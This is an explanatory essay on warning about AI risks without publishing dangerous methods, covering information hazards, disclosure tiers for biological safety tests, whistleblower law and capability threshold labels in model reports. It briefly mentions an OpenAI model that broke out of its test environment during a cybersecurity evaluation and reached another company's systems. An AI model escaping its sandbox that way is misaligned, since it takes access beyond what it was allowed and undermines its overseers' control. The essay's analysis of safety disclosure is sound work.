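# Warning about AI risks while withholding the dangerous technical details

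## What it means to disclose a risk but not the method

Abstracted disclosure means stating that a risk exists, along with its size, trend or cause, while leaving out the details someone would need to produce the harm. Biologists and weapons experts have long had to decide how much to publish about dangers they discover, and people who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same decision. Developers test their newest models for the ability to help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A tester often learns that a model can do something dangerous and exactly how to make it do so at the same time. Legislators, customers and other researchers can use the finding, but the method is useful mainly to people who would repair the model or abuse it.

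Suppose a tester finds that beginners using a new model complete twice as many steps of a hazardous laboratory task as beginners using internet search, and that last year's model made no difference. She could keep the result to herself, or publish it in full, including the task, her questions and the model's answers. She could also raise a vague alarm by telling a newspaper that frightening things are coming, but nobody could check that claim or decide what to do about it. In an abstracted disclosure, she would report the comparison with internet search, the change since last year and the number of participants, but leave out the content of the task. Readers could then ask how she measured the difference, and another team could find that she was wrong.

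### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or lets someone cause it. He left out false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious. The paper catalogues these hazards without estimating how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

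Four of his types matter for warnings about AI. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a well-prepared developer can work them out. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it.

An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Bostrom argued that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the most promising ones shortens that search. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom had in mind bad role models, as well as company processes and structures that a rival might copy. A warning about AI might create a template hazard by describing how a group organised a harmful project, since another group could copy the way the work was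 divided even if every technical fact were removed.

A warning without technical detail can still create an attention hazard by drawing attention to a dangerous idea. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, which contained no instructions for making them, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful and started its own programme. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin one.

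Withholding information also carries risks. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a loud public dispute over whether to release information draws attention to it, and that secrecy leaves well-meaning people less able to respond to a danger and more likely to cause an accident.

AI developers have adopted this vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, warns that reports on biological safety tests may increase the risks the tests are meant to measure, and sorts test information into three tiers of disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' published reports on safety tests, flags the items most likely to create information or attention hazards.

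### Seven levels of detail

A statement about a danger can stop at any of several points between "a risk exists" and a usable method:

1. A risk exists: some AI system could contribute to a serious harm.
2. How severe it is: how many people it could hurt, and how likely that is.
3. Which domain: biology, chemistry, computer security, or loss of human control over a system.
4. How capable the system is: what it achieved in tests, next to people or to older systems.
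5. Which general class of method: the broad kind of approach that leads to the harm, without its steps.
6. The specific method: steps, inputs or settings that someone could follow.
7. The working artefact: the finished program, design or substance.

Abstracted disclosure normally stops at the system's capability, though it sometimes includes the general class of method. The list is ordered by level of detail, which only roughly matches the order of danger. Naming the domain can be enough to create an attention hazard, and naming an overlooked domain may help an attacker more than revealing a test score in a well-known one. Idea hazards begin around the system's capability and the class of method. Data hazards come mostly from the specific method and the artefact.

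It is hard in practice to disclose a capability without disclosing the method, because a score means little without some description of the test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the line at elicitation, which means getting a system to show what it can do. It treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest", but notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

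A warning can also give different readers different levels of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts about how to estimate AI risks, says that progress in the field will depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure".

### A drug-discovery model turned to toxicity

In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse the kind of AI software it used to look for medicines. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try it with the company's own software, which proposes new molecules and normally steers away from toxic ones. They set it to favour toxic molecules instead. Scientific American reported in *AI Drug Discovery Systems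 Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the software produced about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new substances that the company's scoring rated as more toxic than a notorious chemical weapon.

Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues were open about the first four levels. They told the public that the risk exists, that it lies in chemistry, and what the system had done with some programming, open data and an ordinary computer. They could only predict its severity, because nobody had made or tested any of the new molecules. The figure of 40,000 counts candidates generated by a computer, and it is unknown how many would work as weapons.

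Their peer-reviewed commentary, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, also named the general class of method. They outlined the specific method but withheld some details, which the peer reviewers could see. They showed the new molecules as points on a plot.

Ekins and Urbina showed two kinds of restraint. They wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line by running the program at all, and they decided not to narrow the results further by computer or test any substance. They also limited what they told people afterwards. In an interview that Mathew Ingram posted, Urbina explained his vagueness: "we were told basically to withhold some of the specifics". Declining to take the next step is the stronger restraint, because a shortlist that was never made can't be leaked.

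The same warning also circulated with less detail. King's College London, one of whose academics co-wrote the paper, announced it in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The announcement told drug-discovery companies that they needed to be more alert to such misuse of their technology. It gives a legislator most of what the paper does, but leaves out much that would matter to a chemist who doubts the claim.

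The team briefed the White House science office. Outside experts disagreed about whether the researchers should have stopped where they did. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that once they could show a potential threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, answered that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought new rules on the software might be premature without evidence that it could readily foster weapons development.

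Her objection is serious, and more openness about the computer run would not have met it. Only work on real substances could have done so, and such work moves towards the working artefact. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people pointing out a weakness to take the fewest possible steps towards an actual hazard, and to leave any move into real biology to professional threat assessors working under security classification. On that advice, Ekins and Urbina were right to stop and leave the question of whether their molecules would work to people who can investigate it in secret and report the answer in general terms.

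### Who gains from each detail

This kind of disclosure affects four parties: the person who knows, the legitimate readers (the public, regulators, other researchers), the people who would misuse the information, and the competitors of whoever owns it. A writer can ask, for each detail, what each party would do with it. Legitimate readers could see from the number of molecules in the drug-discovery case how easy the job had been, while a would-be poisoner could do almost nothing with that number. The withheld details would have let other chemists check the result but would also have helped the poisoner.

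The risk of publicising information depends largely on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues reason that easily discovered information can circulate widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably have it already. If the attackers are many and unskilled, publicising even an easily discovered fact can be risky, since many of them would never have found it alone. A widely available chatbot makes the second situation more likely because it can supply some of the skill that unskilled attackers lack.

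Bostrom distinguished the enemy hazard, in which information strengthens a potential attacker, from the intellectual property hazard, in which a competitor obtains a company's know-how and weakens that company's market position. These hazards correspond to the two usual reasons for withholding details about an AI system, which are public danger and commercial secrecy.

An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot described to him how to carry out a biological attack. As The New York Times reported in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Relman asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen and other specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The warning is clear without the pathogen's name,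 but outsiders who don't know which chatbot it was can't ask the company what it did about the problem. Relman thought the safeguards it added after his tests were insufficient.

A single omission can serve both security and commercial purposes. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, so another tester might have withheld the product's name to avoid pointing attackers to it. AI safety documents often mention the two reasons together. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that disclosing training data to outside evaluators increases "intellectual property and security risks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that makes its sharing with governments subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The Frontier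 Model Forum separates the two reasons more clearly, at least for test methods. It gives datasets with hazardous knowledge as an example of material too sensitive to publish, and custom-built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as an example of proprietary material.

Public danger is a reason to keep a detail from anyone who might misuse it, for as long as it remains dangerous, whereas a trade secret is a reason to keep it from rivals but a weak reason to keep it from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Even Bostrom, who wrote about harmful knowledge, noted that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have cause for scepticism when insiders insist on secrecy. Relman gave a reason for each of his two omissions, so readers could judge them separately.

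### Why employees of AI companies face this choice

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that many potentially catastrophic risks could appear long before a company releases a model. Protected channels for insiders are probably the only way for the public and regulators to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. The same insiders also know the dangerous details and the company's secrets.

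AI company employees' contracts discourage them from speaking out. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that companies can use broad nondisclosure agreements to neutralise whistleblower laws, unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable. Rocket Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken steps on their own whistleblower policies. The concern has some basis, because an employee who copies internal documents wholesale may give a rival years of work along with the evidence of a danger.

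California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, protects employees in risk assessment, safety management and incident response from retaliation when they report violations or disclose critical safety threats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover anyone at an AI company who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls that wording critical because many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal. A general expression of fear probably wouldn't count as specific, so an employee would have to say what the danger is and how large it is, which she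 can usually do without giving the method.

Tech Policy Press uses the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this could have said that a planned test might let a model reach real computers, that she doubted the barriers would hold, and how sure she was. An attacker could do very little with that information. A competitor would learn slightly more, since the warning would reveal that the company had a model strong enough to get out.

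## Deciding which details to leave out

A warning about a dangerous AI system should include a detail only if it improves legitimate readers' decisions by more than it raises the expected harm, given what is already public. Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If a detail raises that chance by Δp and the attack would cause damage D, its benefit to legitimate readers has to exceed Δp × D. For an attack that could kill a million people, a detail that raises the chance by one in 100,000 causes ten more deaths on average. An interesting detail that wouldn't change any legitimate reader's decision doesn't justify even a small rise in risk.

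Nobody can measure Δp directly, but Lewis and colleagues suggest ways to judge it. Information is highly hazardous only if it lets people do significantly more than they could with widely available knowledge. When an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the most dangerous piece is the one that is hardest to discover, which may be a practical skill rather than a scientific result. Information is also more dangerous if it replaces something attackers lack, such as money or equipment. A detail that is harmless today may become dangerous once some technique gets cheap. A writer who is unsure how dangerous a detail is should usually be cautious, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

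Withholding details can also do harm. In one case that Lewis and colleagues describe, researchers reported a new variant of a toxin but kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because nobody had yet developed an antidote. This severely limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether existing antidotes worked. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and that at least limited disclosure might have been better on balance. They would set a higher bar for disclosing information that could contribute to a catastrophe threatening civilisation.

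### What a shorter report costs its readers

David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) shows mathematically that removing details never makes a reader better informed. Blackwell counted as an experiment anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. A safety report fits this description, since what testers write depends, imperfectly, on whether the model is dangerous. Blackwell used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if a reader can do at least as well with it in every possible decision, meaning that she can achieve any expected loss that the other experiment would have allowed.

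Suppose an editor turns a full report, s, into a shorter one, t. She may summarise, delete or blur, but she knows nothing about the model beyond what is in the full report. Her editing rule can then be written as Q(t | s), the probability that she produces t when the full report is s, and the rule is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. The chance of seeing a given short report in each state of the world is

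P(t | state) = Σ Q(t | s) × P(s | state), summed over all possible full reports s.

Blackwell proved that the full report is at least as informative as any version an editor makes by applying a rule for what to cut. A reader with the full report could apply the same rule herself and then do whatever a reader of the short report would do, so she can't be worse off.

For cases with only two states, such as "dangerous" and "safe", Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one report is at least as good as another for every decision, someone could produce the second from the first by such a rule. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) adds that we can compare two-state experiments using only the two kinds of error, which for a safety test are missed dangers and false alarms.

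Abstraction therefore makes a report less useful to some possible reader, unless the removed detail added no information about the danger. A particular reader may still lose nothing, because the detail might not change what she does. The theorem applies equally to attackers, who also learn no more from a shorter report than from the full one. But attackers and other readers can lose very different amounts. A regulator mostly needs to know whether a model is dangerous and how sure the testers are, while an attacker needs to know how to cause the harm, so the details to leave out are the ones only the attacker needs.

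Blackwell's reader can absorb any amount of detail without effort, but real readers can't. A busy legislator may learn more from two pages than from two hundred, which is a reason to write a summary but doesn't by itself justify withholding the rest.

### What a one-word warning is worth

In this invented example, a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 10. Requiring safeguards prevents that loss but causes a loss of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous, so safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 10%. With no report, the regulator doesn't require safeguards and expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

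Now a tester offers a one-word warning. She warns about 90% of dangerous models (the hit rate) and 10% of safe ones (the false-alarm rate). If 5% of models are dangerous, she gives a correct warning 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the time and a false one 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of the time, or 14% altogether. Given a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%.

About two in three of her warnings are false because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. The regulator should still act on every warning, since the 32% chance of danger is well above the 10% threshold. When she is silent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.6%, and the regulator does nothing. It pays for safeguards 14% of the time and misses a danger 0.5% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.14 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.19. Perfect knowledge would lower this to 0.05, the cost of guarding only against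 real dangers, and her one-word warning achieves more than two thirds of that possible saving.

The tester can help further by saying how strong her evidence is. Suppose she gives a strong warning for 80% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, and a weak warning for another 10% of dangerous models and 9% of safe ones. In total, she still warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous is now 81% after a strong warning and less than 6% after a weak one. The regulator acts only on strong warnings, and its expected cost drops to about 0.15, which is 0.04 lower than with the one-word warning. A regulator whose safeguards cost only 0.3 would act on both kinds of warning, so it would gain nothing from knowing how strong the evidence is.

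| What the regulator receives | What it does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Never requires safeguards | 0.50 |
| One-word warning (90% hits, 10% false alarms) | Acts on every warning | 0.19 |
| Warning marked strong or weak | Acts on strong warnings only | 0.15 |
| One-word warning from a better test (99% hits, 2% false alarms) | Acts on every warning | 0.07 |
| Perfect knowledge | Acts only on real dangers | 0.05 |

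Better testing closes most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.05. Publishing the dangerous method would leave the regulator with the same missed dangers and false alarms, and it could make matters worse. If publication helped attackers and raised the loss for an unguarded danger from 10 to 14, the expected loss under the one-word warning would rise from 0.19 to 0.21. Publication might help indirectly if outside experts used the method to find faults in the test. The benefit would then come from lower error rates, which a few experts reading the method in private might be enough to achieve.

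### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI developers have to make such choices for whole categories of information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, proposed three tiers for the information in reports on biological safety tests. The first tier is for the public, the second is for trusted networks (government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors, among others), and the third is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer itself. The proposal uses an asterisk to mark items whose tier may change depending on the test results.

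| Tier | Item | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question | State it clearly, without revealing a hazardous scenario |
| | Scientific domain | Name the field and perhaps the sub-field |
| | High-level evaluation methods | Describe the type of test and its general content |
| | Methods of public benchmarks | Report in full |
| | Participant profile | Describe participants' expertise in biology and experience with the AI system |
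| | Models tested* | Name them, without drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones |
| | Task examples* | Give examples that contain nothing hazardous |
| | Analysis methodology* | Explain the calculations well enough for others to criticise them |
| | Key high-level findings* | Give scores and overall risk levels, with and without safeguards |
| | Public benchmark results | Report in full |
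| | Study limitations | Admit doubts about sample size, bias and how far the results generalise |
| 2. Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models* | Share complete accounts of how harm could happen, but keep the gravest mostly private |
| | In-depth evaluation methods | Share the detailed research design and sensitive datasets |
| | Detailed analysis and interpretation* | Explain what the results imply for real-world harm |
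| | High-level model enhancements* | Describe how testers increased the model's abilities |
| 3. Private | Specific model vulnerabilities* | Tell only those who need to know, at least until someone fixes the problem |
| | Training data | Keep private the data that improved the model's performance on biology tests |
| | Private datasets | Share with developers, evaluators or security officials who need them |

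Eight of the eighteen items carry an asterisk. For instance, a high-level finding should normally be public, but the Forum would hold it back if it confirmed a specific new biological threat. Example tasks move to a lower tier if they contain hazardous information, and details of the analysis do too if they specify an ability someone could misuse. However, details of a vulnerability may circulate more widely after the developer fixes it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

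The Forum gives conflicting advice on whether testers should name a publicly available model when they find a serious vulnerability in it. It recommends naming models that are already publicly available, even though this may increase the hazard, because outside security experts could then help with the problem. But it also says that nobody should publish which model was tested if the results reveal an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk.

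The Forum's general rule is also stricter than the basic test. The Forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so won't create information or attention hazards, while the basic test would allow some hazard in exchange for a larger benefit. The difference matters for the statement that an unnamed model can be exploited by an unnamed method, which the Forum places in the second tier. Read literally, the Forum's rule means David Relman should not have told a newspaper about the chatbot he tested, even though he named neither it nor the pathogen. By the basic test, his account probably deserved publication, because it was of little use to attackers and gave voters and legislators a reason to ask what companies do with such findings.

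Experts the Forum consulted disagreed most openly about model enhancements, also called elicitation techniques. Testers may fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen material) or add software that lets it use tools. Readers who don't know what the testers did can't interpret a low score, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have spent an afternoon on a job that a determined attacker would pursue for months. However, a full description of the techniques could help that attacker. Many experts wanted the techniques published, but too few agreed for them to go in the first tier.

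As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on enhancement or a general principle such as tool use, and keeping further detail private or within trusted networks. The number of hours does well on the basic test, because a regulator can use it to judge how seriously to take a reassuring score, while an attacker would learn almost nothing from it about how to get a better one.

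### How abstract statements leak

An abstract statement can reveal more than its writer intends, even if every sentence in it looks harmless. For example, it can confirm that something is possible. In *Anonymous answers*, an expert interviewed by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recalled that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets.

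An imitator can make the same calculation as the regulator. Suppose he thinks a harmful project has a 5% chance of working, and success would be worth ten times the effort of trying, so he leaves it alone. If a report raises his estimate to 32%, the attempt becomes worthwhile, just as the regulator decides to act. He would have to find the method, and he may now run into the regulator's safeguards, so releasing the warning can still be right. But the writer should confirm only what the regulator needs. "The model substantially helped beginners with hazardous laboratory work" supports a decision on safeguards without revealing which project succeeded.

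Facts can also become dangerous when combined. Lewis and colleagues note that one piece of a puzzle is less hazardous when many other pieces remain unknown. Each publication therefore makes the next one riskier. For example, a tester might tell a journalist about a serious weakness in an unnamed model that she examined in May. Her employer's website lists its clients, and one client's model report mentions an outside test in May. Anyone who reads all three sources can identify the vulnerable model, even though no single source identifies it.

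A writer therefore has to check each detail against everything already public, including other people's documents, as well as the rest of her own report. She also has to consider the details together, because three facts may each be safe to publish alone but dangerous in combination. In that case, she should first release the one readers need most, since publishing it may make the others unsafe to release.

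Leaving out details can also reveal a result, if the amount of detail depends on that result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. Each policy is reasonable by itself, but together they let readers infer from a report with few details that the model crossed the threshold.

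Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and developers publish detailed reports on 95% of safe models but only 5% of dangerous ones, and thin reports on the rest. Thin reports on safe models make up 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of all reports, and thin reports on dangerous models make up 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%. Half of all thin reports are therefore about dangerous models, so a reader who sees one should raise her estimate of danger from 5% to 50% based on the lack of detail alone.

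This does little damage if the developer announces the risk level anyway. It is more serious to reveal what kind of danger the testers found. The Forum allows groups to keep the biological sub-field private depending on the results. If last year's report named five sub-fields and this year's names four, attackers can see where to look. A developer can prevent this by deciding what each report will contain before the tests begin, and by using the same headings and level of detail whatever the results. But this also makes reassuring reports less detailed and harder to check. Outsiders could examine the reassuring claims in private, but then the public has to take the outsiders' word for them.

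### When publication helps defenders

The basic test is who can use a detail, and publishing research sometimes helps defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. Publication helps them most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the research but not to have produced it. Defenders gain if publication prompts more work on the problem, and if an adequate defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it.

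OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that generates text, shows why independent discovery matters. In 2019 the company published smaller versions and held back the largest for fear of misuse. Students then built their own replica. OpenAI had already described what the model could do and broadly how it worked, so withholding the finished version could only delay people with enough skill and computing power. Everyone else had to wait until somebody shared a copy.

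Shevlane and Dafoe point out that much of the debate about publishing AI research borrowed its ideas from computer security. People who find a flaw in software often tell the manufacturer first and publish once there is a repair. Publishing software flaws often favours defence, because the manufacturer can write a patch and easily send it to users. AI research may expose weaknesses that nobody can repair this way. If a model writes convincing lies, no software update can make people harder to deceive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI researchers can't assume openness favours defence as it often does with software flaws.

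The distinction still helps in deciding what to release, though it now separates some AI systems from others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. A way around those safeguards is then like an ordinary software flaw, and the tester should give the company the full method while telling the public only that a problem exists. If a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that details might circulate after 12 months. This suits the chatbot much better than the downloadable model, whose weakness may be just as usable a year later.

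When no repair is possible, publishing the method does little to help defenders unless they can use it to build some other protection. A warning about the capability still gives them time to prepare. Sometimes neither publishing nor withholding is safe. Lewis and colleagues discuss laboratory research on how a dangerous animal virus might become contagious among people. Publishing the results could help someone misuse them, but withholding them could make it harder for health authorities to recognise the same changes in nature.

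### The charge that attention hazards are easy to invoke

Several of the biosecurity experts whose answers 80,000 Hours published thought their field used secrecy too much. One had no good estimate of how likely malicious actors are to try anything, and suspected that much of the concern was overblown if few would try hard. Another argued that adversaries able to exploit new biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature, so they would learn nothing new from a statement that something is theoretically possible. People without the skill might get a new idea from it but would find it very hard to carry out.

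A more damaging complaint is that outsiders can't check a claim of hazard. One expert said that a few people had used such concerns to gain considerable power and influence in biosecurity. In the expert's view, they made too many mistakes on subjects the expert could judge to be trusted on the rest. The expert suspected that their accounts of the main threats also contained severe errors, but couldn't check. Secrecy can also keep information from the people whose job is to prevent an attack. Companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether a customer's sequence is dangerous, but one interviewee said the government gives them only some of the sequences it worries about.

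*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good), describes how this affects policy. Even senior professionals disagree about what counts as an information hazard, so junior colleagues defer to them without learning their reasons. Advocates then ask governments for expensive measures without being able to fully explain why. The post estimates that high-grade respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, excluding storage, and would last about five years. A government would reasonably want to know what threat justifies the expense, but advocates may feel unable to give a detailed answer.

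The expert who recalled the atomic bomb takes the opposite view, and would make information public only when absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience. Al-Qaeda's response to American fears of bioterrorism gives this view some support. A single case can't show how often warnings inspire attacks, but it is evidence that attention hazards are real. The damage could also be enormous and irreversible, so a lack of good figures doesn't make the risk negligible.

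Both sides rely mostly on anecdotes and professional judgement, and the interviews can't show how common either mistake is. The case against secrecy is most convincing for DNA manufacturers, policymakers and others who could reduce the danger, while the case for caution is most convincing for publicity to everyone. Even the most cautious expert wanted to reach selected policymakers and specialists, and one who favoured publicising vulnerabilities distinguished briefing policymakers from immediately writing a newspaper opinion piece.

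The tone of a warning matters as well as its detail. One interviewee worried less about technical information than about exciting stories in which a lone attacker kills a billion people from a garage. The interviewee thought an honest account of the expense, the obstacles and the likelihood of getting caught would discourage potential attackers. The public version of a warning can describe those difficulties in general terms, which makes it more accurate and less attractive to imitators, but it shouldn't explain how to overcome them.

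People who invoke an attention hazard should also have to justify it. They can say, at least to a trusted reviewer, what kind of attacker would benefit, what the detail would add to public knowledge and when they will reconsider. This would expose some weak claims and some cases where people have other motives for secrecy. One expert noted that governments often avoid accusing other countries of having biological weapons, for diplomatic reasons rather than because the information is hazardous. A grantmaker who commented on the forum post listed publishing time, donor relations and public relations among the obstacles to openness at their own organisation. The post proposes a written manual on what counts as hazardous, a hotline for people who are unsure and a moderated private forum. A manual would be especially useful to AI testers, who could consult it before they knew their results and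 before anyone had a reason to want those results kept quiet.

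## Reporting capability levels instead of methods

A developer can warn people about a model without publishing the method by reporting how capable the model is. It might announce that the model has crossed a threshold, or compare its test score with that of human experts. It might also report the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other tools such as internet search, or the share of attempts in which someone completes a realistic task. Developers publish many of these results in model reports, also called system cards or model cards, which describe the safety tests of a new model. An attacker learns little from these results, but other readers can also learn less than they think, often because the developer omitted details that would have been safe to publish.

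### Threshold labels

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator defines in advance and that triggers safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and work out how to exploit them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

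The label resembles the one-word warning in the earlier example, except that OpenAI has published what the word means. Readers could see why the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and would limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities, but the label didn't show how far past the threshold Astra was or how often its attacks succeeded. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities matches the condition about unknown flaws, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the model also meets the other condition.

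OpenAI filled some of these gaps with test results. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data. It built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added that the results came from a version with special access for security work, not the one most customers would get.

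Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as a CB-1 model and found that it does not reach CB-2.

Anthropic reached the same pair of findings for two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. But it estimates that Opus 5.5 is well ahead of both in the abilities relevant to new weapons, and it gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which also restrict some legitimate biology research. The labels alone would make the three models look equally dangerous. They also wouldn't show that Anthropic ran only automated tests of Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities, without the additional tests with human experts and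 participants that it uses for its most advanced models. It is therefore worth adding a sentence on where each model sits between the two thresholds and what kind of tests support that placement, as Anthropic's summaries do.

### When a label misleads

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI based that conclusion on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments. It said 25 days later that Astra had reached that level. "Cannot rule out" means only that the company has failed to show that the model is safe, not that the model has the capability.

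A company that rules out a dangerous ability only when it puts the chance below 5% would say "cannot rule out" at both 6% and 90%. The regulator in the earlier example, who requires safeguards when the chance of danger exceeds 10%, should act only at 90%, but can't tell from the phrase which case applies. The company could give a rough probability, or at least say what test result would have settled the question.

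Developers have good reasons to act before they are sure, since safeguards added after the proof may come too late. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds for dangerous weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI planned for each new model as though it could reach High, the cybersecurity level below Critical. Such labels are precautions. A developer that treats a model as CB-1, for example, has not necessarily shown that the model is CB-1, so a journalist who reports the label as a measured ability overstates the evidence.

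Labels from different companies don't form a single scale. OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do without human guidance, while Anthropic defines CB-1 by how much a model can help someone with only basic training. OpenAI's own levels also involve different kinds of ability, since a model can reach High just by giving meaningful help with a complex intrusion. A legislature that wanted the same safeguards from every company would have to write its own definition, because a rule about "the second-highest level" would cover different abilities at each company.

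A company can also change what its labels mean. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' documents, describes a change to the CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier wording focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks more demanding, because a model might help a competent team a great deal without being able to replace such specialists.

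The difference may have mattered soon after the May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, which the entry cites. In June Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers who know only that the model fell short of CB-2 would miss that warning, and they can't tell whether it would have fallen short under the earlier wording. When a company rewords a threshold, it could report its next finding under both versions without revealing anything hazardous.

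Outsiders have trouble checking such close judgments. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also falls short of CB-2, and noted that the finding depends on tests that take a lot of human work. Few outside groups would have the resources to repeat those tests, even with access to the model and the questions.

### Test scores and human experts

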